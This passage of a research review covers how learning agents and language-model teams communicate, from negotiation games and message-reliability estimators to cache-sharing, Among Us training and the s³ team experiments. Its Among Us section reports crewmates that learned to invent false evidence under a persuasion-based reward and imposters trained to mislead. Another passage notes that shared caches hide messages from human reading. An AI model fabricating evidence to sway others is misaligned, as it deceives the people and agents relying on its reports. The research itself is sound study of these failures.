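A vaguer message can still work. If "low" means below 0.3 and "high" means above it, the receiver's best guesses are the midpoints of the two ranges, 0.15 and 0.65. When the number is exactly 0.3, the sender wants a guess of 0.4, which is equally far from both. The sender does better with "low" for any smaller number and with "high" for any larger one, so it has no reason to lie. If the sender wants the guess to be only 0.05 too high, the pair can use three ranges. If it wants the guess to be 0.25 or more too high, no message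 can convey information about the number.

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) studied networks that had to learn, rather than players who already reason perfectly about each other. Two agents had to divide up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had a secret value, from 0 to 10, for each kind of item. They took turns proposing divisions until one accepted the other's proposal, and if they ran out of turns, both got nothing. The limit varied at random between 4 and 10 turns, because with a fixed limit the first agent could wait and make a lopsided offer at the last moment.

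The agents had up to two channels. One showed each proposal to the other agent, and a proposal was binding once accepted. The other carried strings of arbitrary symbols, which were cheap talk. With only the symbols available, proposals still determined the division, but the other agent couldn't see them. Cao and colleagues trained some pairs on individual rewards and others on the sum of both agents' rewards. They then measured how much of the highest possible joint reward each pair obtained:

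| Reward in training | Symbols only | Symbols and visible proposals | No communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's own | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| The sum of both | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Agents with individual rewards did not benefit from the free symbols. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol, and the two agents randomly alternated in claiming all the items. But when they could see each other's binding proposals, they learned to compromise, and each kept the items it valued most.

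Agents with a shared reward did best with the free symbols. The second agent used them to describe its values, and the first compared these with its own and worked out the division. A separate classifier recovered 81 per cent of the second agent's values from the messages, against 20 per cent by chance, but only 26 per cent of the first agent's. Reward rose only from 0.95 to 0.99, because a pair with a shared reward does well even without messages if one agent takes everything it values.

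Whether these agents used cheap talk therefore depended on their reward. Cao and colleagues' suggestion that language needs cooperation to emerge is less certain. Sobel and Crawford's result allows for vague messages when interests differ only slightly, but Cao and colleagues took the theory to predict no communication as soon as interests diverge. The agents also had no memory of earlier games, so they couldn't punish a liar. Cao and colleagues suspected that cheap talk would matter more in repeated games. Jha and colleagues later studied the effect of individual rewards using language models.

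A further experiment paired one agent with a community of ten, some selfish and some cooperative, and sometimes gave each member a name tag. A selfish agent learned to tell from the tags whom it could exploit. When it moved first and could see proposals, and only one of the ten was cooperative, its score against that member rose from 0.81 without tags to 0.96 with them. Knowing who is speaking would also help a receiver decide whom to believe, but here the agents used it to exploit partners rather than to check what they said. Only one community made real use of the symbols. It had no tags, and each member used the symbols differently with the same partner instead of settling on a common code.

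### Learning to discount a bad message

A shared reward removes the motive to mislead, but messages can still be wrong. Researchers working on robots and other agents with wireless links worried that noise or outsiders might alter messages on the way. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2021) described an early defence in which a detector picked out the suspicious message and a second network tried to reconstruct the original. Both parts were necessary, because the team did not recover properly when the researchers replaced the reconstruction with a random message or repaired a randomly chosen agent's message.

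Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, objected that a useful message contains something the receiver doesn't know, so the receiver can't be expected to reconstruct it. Their alternative, ADMAC, estimates how reliable each message is and reduces the influence of doubtful ones. For example, an agent has good reason to doubt a message that places a target somewhere it has already searched and found empty.

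An ADMAC agent first gives every available action a score based on its own observation and its memory of earlier steps. Each incoming message then produces its own set of scores for the same actions. A separate network, the reliability estimator, looks at the message together with the agent's observation and memory and gives the message a weight between 0 and 1. The agent adds everything up:

total score = own score + the sum of (weight × message's score)

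A standard formula, softmax, converts the totals into probabilities. Suppose an agent gives going to a square a score of 0 and searching elsewhere a score of 1, and a message adds 3 to the score for the square. At full weight, the totals are 3 and 1, and the agent has an 88 per cent chance of going to the square. At a weight of 0.1, the totals are 0.3 and 1, and the chance falls to 33 per cent. The agent can therefore decide how much a message should count without deciding whether it is true or false.

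First, the agents learned the task together by reinforcement learning, using unaltered messages. Yu and colleagues then altered some messages and recorded how the agents would have responded. They labelled a message reliable if it gave an above-average score to the action that the agent would most probably have chosen without any alterations. They collected about 300,000 examples this way. Finally, they trained the estimator to predict the labels.

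The agents learned to send messages by reinforcement learning and to judge them by supervised learning. The labels marked a message as reliable if it pointed to the best action, even if it had been altered, and as unreliable otherwise, even if it was genuine.

Yu and colleagues tested teams of five agents on three tasks:

- In Food Collector, each agent looks for its own food and broadcasts the position of any food that belongs to another agent. The researchers fixed the form of these messages in advance.
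- In Predator Prey, all five agents have to reach the same fixed target on a grid of 100 squares. They can see very little of the grid and have to learn what to send.
- In Treasure Hunt, each agent knows where its own treasure is but can't collect it. It has to learn to guide the others there.

The tests altered messages in four ways: adding random noise, substituting the most harmful of ten random messages, making a single change calculated to lead the agent away from its best action, and making five smaller changes of that kind. None exactly matched the alterations the estimator had seen in training. The chance that a given message was altered ranged from zero to 30 per cent.

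ADMAC teams finished fastest overall. Teams that had trained with altered messages but had no estimator resisted them fairly well, but were slightly slower when every message was genuine. Another defence used the consensus among the messages. This protected agents from a few bad messages but made them ignore information that only one teammate had. Teams using it were slow even when every message was genuine.

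The estimator's accuracy varied by task. Recall is the share of the relevant messages that a classifier finds, and precision is the share of its finds that are correct. When 30 per cent of messages were altered, the results were:

| Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Food Collector | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Predator Prey | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Treasure Hunt | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The estimator did worst on Treasure Hunt, which is also the task where communication mattered most. Each agent there has information that no teammate can check, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that messages with unique information are hard to judge. Agent D in the four-number task has the same difficulty, since it can't see B's number. When the researchers simulated a perfectly accurate estimator for comparison, the teams were faster still, so better judgement would have helped.

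These messages were lists of numbers, and an altered list may look unusual for reasons unrelated to its content, whereas a false sentence can look exactly like a true one. ADMAC is good evidence that agents can learn to discount messages that conflict with what they have seen, but weaker evidence that they could spot a plausible error in a language they share.

### Passing internal states instead of text

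Using reinforcement learning to train language models to write messages resembles RIAL, because the reward is the only feedback. DIAL's method doesn't transfer directly, because it passes errors back through continuous messages, and text consists of discrete tokens.

Some researchers have therefore returned to messages made of numbers. As a language model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache, which it uses to produce each new token. Agents with the same architecture can share this cache instead of a written summary. *KVMARK* (2026) describes how the recipient then continues as if it had produced the stored results itself.

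Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Communicate*, trained agents to use this channel with a method called DiffMAS. The agents work in sequence. Each one adds to a shared cache without writing text, and the last one reads the whole cache and writes the answer. Training compares that answer with the correct one and adjusts a small set of added weights. This is supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, and it used little data. For example, the agents tested on mathematics and science were trained on 210 mathematics problems.

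In the paper's equations, errors can flow back through every agent, as in DIAL. But its training diagram shows updates only to the last agent's added weights, after the earlier agents have built the cache. If the experiments worked this way, the last agent learned to read the cache better without its partners learning to write it better, which would be closer to training with fixed partners than to co-training.

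With the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, DiffMAS solved 76.7 per cent of the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. A single agent and a team that exchanged text both solved 50.0 per cent. Most of this gain came from learning the task, though. When the researchers fine-tuned the text team's model on the same data, it also reached 76.7 per cent:

| Test | DiffMAS | Text team with the same training data |
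|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 60.1% | 53.5% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.8% | 81.2% |

DiffMAS did better on the other three tests. The gap on AIME 2025 is two problems out of 30, so the last two tests are better evidence. Even on those two, the text model was fine-tuned as a single agent, while DiffMAS was trained on the work of the whole team, so training a text team together might have closed some of the gap.

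A cache saves the sender from writing out its results and the recipient from processing them again, and it can preserve details that a summary would leave out. But people can't read a cache the way they can read a text message to notice that an agent has passed on a wrong number or misunderstood its task. Text also works between any two models, whereas separately trained models need extra alignment before one can use another's internal states, as *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) points out. A cache can also carry private information that nobody meant to share, a risk that *LCGuard* (2026) tries to reduce.

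It also becomes harder to tell whether agents are communicating at all. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) uses a test much like the one Lowe and colleagues recommended. It swaps the caches between problems and checks whether the recipient does worse. Because the swapped caches are real, the recipient doesn't fail merely from seeing an unfamiliar kind of input.

Judging a message may also be harder when an agent continues from a teammate's cache, because it can't clearly separate the teammate's conclusions from its own. With text, the agent can treat the message as a claim, consider who made it and compare it with other evidence. *KVMARK* proposes a hidden mark that breaks if somebody alters the cache, but the mark can't show whether the original sender was mistaken. According to *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026), some designs combine caches with text to keep more control over the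 exchange.

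## Language models trained through discussion

Language models already share a language, so they don't have to invent a code as the small networks did, but researchers still have to decide what to reward. Winning a long game gives little information about any one message in it. In 2025, two groups tied the training signal more closely to the messages. One trained players of a hidden-role game to find the truth in a discussion and to shift each other's beliefs towards it. The other had models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise, and rewarded each answer partly for what the group wrote next.

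### A game with a hidden opponent

Sarkar, Liu and Xia (2025) built a simple version of the video game Among Us for *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Four crewmates and one imposter move around a small grid of rooms, and each player sees only what happens in its own room. The imposter knows everybody's role, while a crewmate knows only its own. Crewmates have tasks to finish and see nothing while they work on one. The imposter can kill a crewmate in the same room, but then has to wait before killing again.

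A player who finds a body can report it, which starts a discussion among all the players. They speak in a random order, twice each, with at most 20 tokens per message. Then they vote, and the player with the most votes leaves the game. Nobody leaves if the vote is tied or a majority abstains. The crewmates win if they vote out the imposter or finish all their tasks, and the imposter wins once only one crewmate is left.

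The winning side gets a reward of 1 and the losing side gets −1. This reward is a poor measure of the quality of a discussion, because a crewmate can vote correctly and still lose, or win despite voting wrongly if the others vote correctly. Sarkar and colleagues therefore added one training signal for listening and another for speaking.

To train listening, the program that runs the game prompts every living crewmate to say whom it would vote for, once before the discussion and again after each message. The answers have no effect on the game. If a crewmate gives the true imposter a probability *p*, its listening loss is −log *p*, which training tries to reduce. The loss falls from 1.39 to 0.69 as *p* rises from 25 to 50 per cent. This part is supervised learning, since the program has the right answer. The name "listening loss" is a little narrow, because a crewmate can also lower the loss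 by making good use of evidence other than messages. For example, a crewmate that saw the murder should be nearly certain who the imposter is before anybody speaks.

Nobody knows the right message in the same way, so Sarkar and colleagues used reinforcement learning for speaking. They added up the probabilities that all living crewmates gave to the true imposter, and rewarded the speaker for the change:

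speaking reward = sum after the message − sum before it

Suppose three crewmates are alive, and they assign the imposter probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, for a total of 1.0. After a message, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, for a total of 1.5, so the speaker receives a reward of 0.5. A message that shifts suspicion from the imposter to an innocent player lowers the total and gives the speaker a negative reward.

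This method addresses the credit assignment problem with little compute, because the trainer can estimate each message's effect without rerunning the game. However, the trainer must know the hidden fact and be able to read the listeners' probabilities. As in the one-bit game, the speaker can learn only if the listeners react to its messages, and training them to listen makes this more likely.

### Silence as a winning strategy

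The crewmates were copies of RWKV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It keeps a running memory of fixed size, which suited games that often reached tens of thousands of tokens per player. A penalty for drifting from the original model kept the discussions in English. When the researchers set the penalty too low, every model trained by reinforcement learning soon produced random tokens.

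When Sarkar and colleagues trained all the crewmates at once, the crewmates sometimes learned to produce an empty line on their turn to speak. Only the imposter spoke, so the others voted it out. In another strategy, the crewmates stayed in the starting room, where they would either witness the murder or see who left. These strategies won nearly every game in the first stage of training. However, an imposter that knew about them could easily make them fail, and so could a single crewmate that hadn't learned the convention.

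The remedy was to freeze one crewmate after its listening training. It couldn't learn a new convention, so the others had to communicate in a way that worked with it. The final method therefore combines co-training and training with a fixed partner. This is a difficulty for the view that agents should all learn together, because updating every crewmate removed the communication that the training was supposed to improve.

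The imposters and crewmates took turns training, each side against an earlier version of the other. The imposters received the ordinary reward for winning plus the speaking reward with its sign reversed, so they earned more by moving the crewmates away from the truth.

### What listening and speaking added

Without training, RWKV models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters both won less than 20 per cent of their games as crewmates. A model trained by reinforcement learning on the game's result alone did much better than either, but was bad at working out who the imposter was. Even a model that started with listening training quickly lost that ability and voted for every player with equal probability.

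Adding the listening loss to reinforcement learning raised the win rate a lot, and adding the speaking reward raised it further by a relatively small amount. The full method won twice as often as reinforcement learning alone and more than three times as often as the untrained 7-billion-parameter model. The speaking reward had a small effect partly because crewmates trained without it already wrote coherent messages and often shared their suspicions. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that training the models to listen had indirectly improved how they spoke.

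In a separate test of model sizes, the researchers trained models only to listen, in games where players moved at random and untrained models wrote the messages. The accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 20 to 62 per cent, and that of the 7-billion-parameter model from 22 to 65 per cent. The untrained models' messages were mostly off topic, so much of this improvement probably came from using the crewmates' own observations better. The win rates do not show how much of the gain from listening came from this skill and how much from judging what other players say.

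The crewmates held up against opponents that adapted to them. After a few rounds of alternating training, their win rate settled between 51 and 56 per cent, depending on the training run. The methods ranked broadly the same on grids of other shapes and with other numbers of tasks. All the methods did better with more crewmates, since a larger crew can survive a wrong vote.

### Invented evidence

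Untrained models tended to role-play and invent a wider story around the game. Trained crewmates often accused the imposter directly, and naming a player generally made the others more likely to vote against that player. Trained crewmates also gave reasons that resembled the game's observations. For example, if a body lay in room (0,1), a crewmate might report that Player Green was leaving that room.

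Some of these reasons were false. In one discussion, the group met because Purple's body was in room (2,0). Green said the body was in room (1,0) and accused Red of killing Blue, who was alive and taking part in the discussion. Red was the imposter, though, and the group voted Red out.

The speaking reward permits invented evidence, because it depends only on what the listeners end up believing. Suppose a crewmate correctly suspects Red but has seen nothing. Admitting that will probably change nobody's mind, so it earns about zero. Claiming to have seen Red do something incriminating moves the others towards the truth and earns a positive reward. The false claim is penalized only if the suspicion is wrong. Crewmates were therefore rewarded for accusing the right player, whether or not they were honest about their evidence.

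Listening training does not correct this either. If invented sightings usually point to the real imposter, a listener trained to find the imposter should trust them. Sarkar and colleagues think such behaviour could be dangerous outside the game. They don't know whether it comes from a small model's poor recall or would persist in larger models.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) suggests rewarding debaters for information gain instead of persuasion. Information gain is how much a message reduces uncertainty about the right answer, given the problem and the earlier messages. This would discourage messages that are convincing but uninformative. It wouldn't necessarily stop invented evidence, though. If a crewmate reports a false sighting only when its suspicion is right, the report still carries information about the imposter. The paper also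 suggests penalizing confident claims about uncertain points, which addresses invented evidence more directly. In a game like this one, a trainer could even check each claim against a record of who was where.

The imposters, whose training did reward false conclusions, learned to talk like the crewmates and to accuse somebody else. Crewmates that hadn't seen the murder tended to support other players' claims, which sometimes helped the imposter. In one game with three players left, Purple twice accused the imposter, Pink, and then voted with Pink against the innocent Orange.

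Larger models show a similar weakness. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested 18 models in their own version of the game and found that models trained with reinforcement learning were comparatively much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. However, win rates don't reliably measure deception, because an imposter can also win in other ways. Mirakhor (2026) studied this problem with 21 model families and more than 8,700 games.

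### Answering, reading and revising

In the second experiment, which had no imposter, *MAPoRL2* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) trained models with a method called MAPoRL. Several models receive the same question and answer it separately. Each then reads all the answers and writes a new one, and this repeats for a set number of rounds. The questions came from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and ANLI, in which a model must decide whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither.

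Another model, the verifier, scores every answer. Its training teaches it to estimate the probability that a solution will end in the correct answer, so it can give a promising attempt a score between 0 and 1. An agent's reward combines the score of its own answer with the scores of everything the group writes afterwards. With one more round to come, the formula is:

reward = (own score now + γ × the group's average score in the next round) ÷ (1 + γ)

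The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later round counts toward an agent's reward. If γ is 1, an agent whose answer scores 0.2 gets a reward of 0.5 when the group then averages 0.8. An agent whose answer scores 0.9 gets the same reward when the group then averages 0.1. A wrong answer that contains a useful idea can therefore earn as much as a right answer that confuses everybody. In the last round, each agent earns only its own score because there are no later answers to influence.

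This is a rougher measure of influence than the one in the Among Us study, because every agent gets credit when the group improves, even one whose answer the others ignored. Park and colleagues also add incentives for agents to correct wrong answers and persuade others of right ones, and they penalize failures to collaborate.

All the agents learn in the same training run, using a multi-agent form of proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO is an older relative of GRPO that trains a second network to predict the reward, then adjusts the policy according to whether the result was better or worse than predicted. Each agent takes the whole exchange so far as input and learns from its own reward. The rewards overlap but differ, which Park and colleagues hoped would encourage the agents to take on different roles.

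The co-trained groups did better than both groups of the same models before training and models trained by supervised learning to imitate discussions. The improvement carried over to unfamiliar kinds of question, for example when models trained on ANLI had to solve mathematics problems. This transfer is better evidence that the models had learned something about discussion than improvement on familiar questions, because practice on ANLI teaches little mathematics. But neither baseline had received reinforcement learning on its own answers. Such training often helps on mathematics by itself, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from learning together.

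### The comparison with training one agent

Park and colleagues conclude that training single models is not enough to produce collaboration. The published abstract (Park, 2025) repeats this conclusion, but it reports the benefit of co-training relative to the same models before training. The direct comparison between one learner and two comes from a small mathematical game that involved no language models.

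In each turn of that game, two players choose between collaborating and acting independently. Acting independently gives a higher reward at first. If the players collaborate enough during the game, both reach a state called synergy, in which each earns the highest reward, 1.

Take a game of two turns in which acting independently pays 0.5 and collaborating pays 0.3, and in which synergy in the second turn requires both players to collaborate in the first. The partner collaborates with probability π. The learner's expected total is then:

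- 0.3 + π × 1 + (1 − π) × 0.5, or 0.8 + 0.5π, if it collaborates in the first turn
- 0.5 + 0.5, or 1, if it acts independently in both turns

Collaborating is worthwhile when π, the probability that the partner collaborates, is at least 0.4. The learner does better alone if the partner collaborates 30 per cent of the time, but should collaborate if the partner does so 60 per cent of the time, even though the partner's behaviour is fixed. Park and colleagues describe their simplest case as needing one collaborative action in total, but the condition they give fits a game in which both players have to collaborate.

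In this example, two learners can do better still, earning 1.3 each if both always collaborate. Whether they reach that point depends on how often they collaborate at the start. If both begin by collaborating half the time, each gains by doing it more, but if both begin at 30 per cent, each gains by doing it less, and they can end up acting independently for good.

Park and colleagues also ran games of 10 and 20 turns. The fixed partner collaborated at random 50, 60 or 70 per cent of the time, and the learner's best response was mostly to avoid collaborating. When the researchers calculated both players' policies together, the pair collaborated much more. This shows that a partner's behaviour can make collaboration unprofitable. But the fixed partner did not respond to what the learner did, which makes it more like a scripted peer than a frozen language model that reads messages and answers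 them. Frozen language models did help as partners in Feng and colleagues' experiment.

### Comparisons that used language models

Liu and colleagues' method, MAGRPO, uses a team reward and is a better comparison, though it involves no discussion. Zhang describes MAGRPO as the first work in the survey to systematically treat collaboration between language models as cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning.

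In the coding test, Liu and colleagues trained two models with 3 billion parameters each. One wrote a helper function and the other wrote the main function, and neither saw the other's work. The reward covered valid code, passing tests and proper use of the helper. The researchers also trained a single model with 7 billion parameters on the same kind of problem. They used HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, and CoopHumanEval, a set they assembled from problems that divide naturally into parts. The share of tests passed was:

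| Coders | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| One 7B model, untrained | 64.8% | 63.4% |
| One 7B model, trained alone | 65.6% | 66.7% |
| Two 3B models, untrained, one round of discussion | 41.2% | 41.9% |
| Two 3B models, trained together, one attempt | 61.6% | 71.2% |
| Two 3B models, trained together, with error reports and a further attempt | 68.4% | 75.0% |

The last row can't be fairly compared with the single model, which received no error reports. With one attempt each, the trained pair did worse than the trained single model on the standard problems and better on those chosen for collaboration. Training clearly taught the pair to fit the two functions together. The main coder often added a backup in case the helper's function failed, which is sensible because it can't inspect the helper's work.

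Liu and colleagues also trained two smaller models to write a short and a long summary of the same post. Their reward rose to 94.5 out of 100, compared with 36.7 for a single untrained model. The reward measured the summaries' lengths, shared vocabulary and use of linking words, but not their accuracy, so the result is mainly evidence that two models can learn to coordinate the form of their summaries.

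*Stronger-MAS* (2025) reports a much larger advantage. Single-agent reinforcement learning reached between 14 and 47 per cent on planning tasks, while teams trained with the paper's method reached between 96.0 and 99.5 per cent. Gains averaged 3.87 to 7.62 per cent on coding and 9.0 to 17.93 per cent on mathematics. The method compares an agent's output only with other outputs from the same agent at the same turn, because a planner in its first turn and a checker in its third face different problems. Zhang notes that GRPO is unstable when researchers apply it unchanged to several agents.

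These are strong results for trained teams, but a team differs from a single agent in both how it works and how it learned. One way to isolate the effect of co-training would be to compare models trained together in a team with individually trained models placed in the same team.

Work on debate, however, shows that not every improvement in discussion requires co-training. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains a single model on disagreements among its own answers, without a partner that learns at the same time. The model learns to give a good first answer, and when and how to revise it after seeing a conflicting one. This improved its results on several sets of reasoning problems, both alone and in debates with other agents. Co-training may still be better for learning to write messages, since the conflicting answers in self-debate don't react to anything the model sends.

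Co-training can also leave agents dependent on familiar partners. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) trained pairs of models to debate GSM8K problems over three rounds. It compared ordinary PPO, in which each agent learns independently, with SRPO, a method meant to make agents robust to changes in a partner's behaviour. Agents trained with SRPO did better with partners from other training runs than those trained with PPO. They also kept reasoning correctly more often when paired with an untrained 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which was likely to make mistakes. The Llama pairing comes close to testing judgement, because the researchers counted only the trained agent's accuracy.

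### Who could lie, and who could refuse to believe it

The two discussion experiments put their agents in very different positions when a message was false:

| | Among Us study | MAPoRL |
|---|---|---|
| Source of false messages | An imposter with a reward for misleading, and crewmates that invented evidence | Honest mistakes by other agents |
| Reward for influence | Moving crewmates' beliefs towards the true imposter | Better answers from the group in later rounds, with extra incentives for correction and persuasion |
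| Agents that learned together | All crewmates but one, with imposters trained in turn | All |
| Clues for judging a message | The listener's own observations and the rest of the discussion | The listener's own reasoning and the other agents' answers |
| Turn order | Random, two messages each | Every agent answers in every round |

Crewmates in Among Us had to reject some messages to win, so training rewarded them for judging messages well. But Sarkar and colleagues did not measure how often crewmates believed true and false claims. A win doesn't necessarily reflect good judgement of messages, since a crew can also win by finishing its tasks or because one member saw the murder.

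In MAPoRL, each agent wrote its next answer from the question and all the agents' earlier answers. The reward favoured answers that the verifier rated as correct, which gave agents a reason to reject their peers' mistakes. But a group can also improve because agents that were wrong adopt a right answer, so a better group result does not show how well its members reject wrong ones. Because agents also had an incentive to persuade each other, they could get more reward for spreading a wrong answer if the verifier scored it highly. Other researchers have trained models directly to resist bad persuasion while accepting good corrections.

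The experiments also left out much of what makes sending messages difficult. Their formats fixed when each agent spoke and delivered every message to everyone, so no agent had to choose a recipient, interrupt its work to report a discovery or decide whether a message was worth opening. The crewmates' messages were shorter than most sentences in a technical report, and their model was far smaller than those that companies now run in groups. A larger model may need less help to write a clear message, but it still has to decide when to send one. Jha and colleagues removed the turn order and let the agents make those decisions.

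## The s³ experiment: agents that learn when to share and when to read

In November 2026, Jha and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published s³, a method for training teams of agents that have no leader, roles or turns. A team consists of several copies of one small open model, each working on its own copy of the task.

All the agents start at once. When a message arrives, the software that runs the team adds a notice to the recipient's context, giving the number of unread messages from each sender but not their text. The recipient can open them immediately, later or never. The software pauses each agent after at most 1,024 tokens, so a notice can reach an agent in the middle of a long stretch of reasoning. An agent with nothing to do can go idle, which uses no tokens, until the next message wakes it. Agents get new random names for every attempt,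 so a team can't rely on a convention such as leaving the final answer to agent 1.

The agents' prompt for the number task included an example of a broadcast, instructions to share their own number and read their partners' messages, and a warning not to count repeated claims as independent verification. The agents still had to learn when to send, whether to write to one teammate or all of them, and when to stop and read.

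### One score for the whole team

Every member of a team receives the same reward:

*R* = *S* × (1 − 0.25 × share of the team's token allowance spent)

*S* is 1 if at least one agent reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. A team that succeeds after using half its token allowance scores 0.875, and one that uses all of it scores 0.75. A failed team scores 0 no matter how few tokens it used, because penalizing failed teams for token use would reward agents for giving up early.

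Eight teams attempt each problem, and GRPO compares their rewards, treating each team as one attempt.

Suppose all eight teams succeed, four after using 20 per cent of their allowance and four after using 60 per cent. The first four each get a reward of 0.95 and the other four get 0.85, so the mean is 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.05. Tokens from the first four teams then get an advantage of +1, and tokens from the others get −1. So once teams nearly always succeed, even a small penalty for using tokens has a strong effect on training and discourages unnecessary messages.

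### Sharing numbers

The number task, in which agents pool private numbers from 1 to 99, gets harder as the team grows. If each transfer of a number succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that a particular agent in a team of *N* ends up with every number is:

*q*^(*N* − 1)

When *q* is 0.9, this chance is 0.73 among four agents and 0.21 among sixteen. A transfer fails if the sender sends nothing, or if the recipient doesn't open the message or miscopies the number. Another agent may complete the list instead, but if one agent never sends its number, its teammates can complete the list only by guessing.

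Jha and colleagues used Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, for this task. Before training, teams of four solved 1.6 per cent of the problems set aside for testing. After 200 updates with the team reward, they solved 93 per cent.

The researchers compared this with two other ways of training the same model on the same number of attempts. Imitating successful teams reached 35 per cent, and rewarding each agent only if its own list was correct reached 13 per cent. A model trained by imitation copies everything a successful team wrote, including redundant messages, and learns nothing from failed teams. Only about 3 per cent of teams succeeded at first, so each update had roughly seven successful teams out of 256 to learn from.

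Early in training, about half the teams included an agent that never sent its number, and most of the others held conversations through direct messages. In a few teams, every agent broadcast exactly once, and these teams succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than the conversational teams on the same problem. With the team reward, broadcasting became more common. Agents first repeated their broadcasts, but in the last 20 updates each team sent an average of 4.19 broadcasts and almost no direct messages. By then, agents sent 95 per cent of messages on their first turn.

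Agents also learned to think less before sending. At the start of training, an agent's first stretch of reasoning was 700 words or more, so a teammate's message often arrived before the agent had sent anything. About 40 per cent of the agents interrupted this way never sent a message, compared with about 12 per cent of the others. By the end, the typical first stretch was 65 words, and every agent sent its number before a notice could arrive. Agents were partly adapting to the software's notices and pauses, so they might learn different timing with different software.

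The reasons for failure changed as well:

| Cause of failure (share of failed teams) | Start of training | Team reward, later | Individual reward, later | Imitation, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent never sent a message | 53% | 13% | 74% | 38% |
| An agent asked for numbers without giving its own | 17% | 1.5% | 9% | 15% |
| A number arrived but nobody opened the message | 10% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 8% |
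| An agent had every number but submitted a wrong one | 6% | 71% | 6% | 22% |

With the team reward, agents largely solved the communication problem, and most of the remaining failures came from copying errors. Across the three training methods, a quarter of the misstated numbers were forty-two, the number used in the prompt's example broadcast.

Jha and colleagues then tested the same weights in larger teams. The success rate was still at least 85 per cent with six agents, but it fell to about 55 per cent with eight and about 18 per cent with twelve. Every method struggled with sixteen. The paper's headline claim is that teams of eight solved more than 25 times as many problems as the strongest alternative, but that alternative solved fewer than 3 per cent.

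This drop is steeper than the formula predicts if transfers stay equally reliable. An agent that collects every number 93 per cent of the time in a team of four should do so 84 per cent of the time in a team of eight and 77 per cent in a team of twelve. Larger teams therefore probably made each step less reliable. An agent in a team of sixteen must track 15 senders and copy out 16 numbers, after training only with lists of four.

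### How individual reward taught agents to stay silent

Under individual reward, agents had a reason to read messages but none to send their own numbers. The share of agents that read messages before sending anything rose to 48 per cent, and many agents eventually sent nothing. Messages also went unread for longer, because many went to agents that were themselves waiting. The typical delay between sending and reading peaked at 69 seconds.

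Jha and colleagues call this a social dilemma because all the agents would do better if everyone shared, but each does better by letting others share first. Late in training, agents that never sent a message were correct 5.6 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 per cent for agents that did. Teams with a silent agent had a success rate about 6 percentage points lower than other teams on the same problem.

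Part of the difference between silent agents and senders arises because a silent agent hurts its teammates' chances. If A doesn't share its number, A can still collect the full list, but B, C and D can't. Training scored each agent against all 32 agents that tried the same problem, including its teammates. Silence could therefore look better than sending even when it didn't improve the silent agent's own chances.

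The agents don't seem to have reasoned their way to this strategy. Only 1 per cent of the silent agents' turns mentioned reward or credit, while 47 per cent included a plan to send their number. Many agents read a teammate's message first, became occupied with their inbox and never sent the number. Under individual reward, the agents had little incentive to break this habit.

Larger models can respond to a similar incentive without training. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) gave models a choice between earning 0.35 for themselves and paying a fee to uncover a danger that threatened a partner. If the agent uncovered the danger, the team succeeded and earned 1 in total, of which the agent received a stated share. With a fee of 0.10, helping left the agent better off only if its share was above 45 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when helping would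 leave it 0.05 worse off, and always helped when it would be 0.05 better off.

Other models were more generous. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46.3 per cent of the decisions in which helping left it worse off, and Fable 5 in 97.9 per cent, although both understood the payoffs. An individual reward therefore doesn't make every model selfish. But Malenfant tested models that were already trained, so these results don't show what happens when training repeatedly reinforces the agents that do best for themselves, which is what Jha and colleagues measured.

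### Searching a maze

The number task requires communication, so it can't test whether messages help agents that could succeed alone. Jha and colleagues tested this with a tree-shaped maze. Each junction has three doors leading deeper, and junctions are ten moves apart. After three junctions, the paths end in 27 rooms, one of which is the exit. The shortest route takes 30 moves, but a methodical search can take up to 780, which is usually too many for one agent to make within its limit of 8,192 tokens.

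Every agent searches its own copy of the same maze, and the team succeeds when any agent reaches the exit. Agents can tell each other which branch they are taking or have finished. The agents used Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model to imitate scripted explorers in smaller mazes. The scripts announced a branch before entering it and reported it once they had checked every door. The model trained alone saw matching demonstrations without messages. The researchers then tested four agents on the larger mazes:

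| Training | Solved before reinforcement learning | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and team reward (s³) | 84.9% | 89.6% |
| Messages and individual reward | 84.9% | 90.6% |
| Team reward without messages | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| Trained alone, best of four | 81.8% | 80.2% |
| Messages and team reward, no demonstrations | 2.6% | 13.5% |
| Trained alone, no demonstrations, best of four | 12.0% | 15.1% |

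Most of the s³ teams' ability came from the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning added 4.7 points to their score, while agents trained alone lost 1.6, which widened the gap from about 3 points to 9. Without demonstrations, the communicating teams did no better than agents trained alone. Their early messages were often made up, such as a claim to know where the exit was.

The s³ teams did 19 points better than teams without messages, but this gap probably overstates the value of messages. The agents without messages started from the same weights as the communicating agents, which had learned to search with teammates' help. Without that help, they did worse than agents trained alone from the start.

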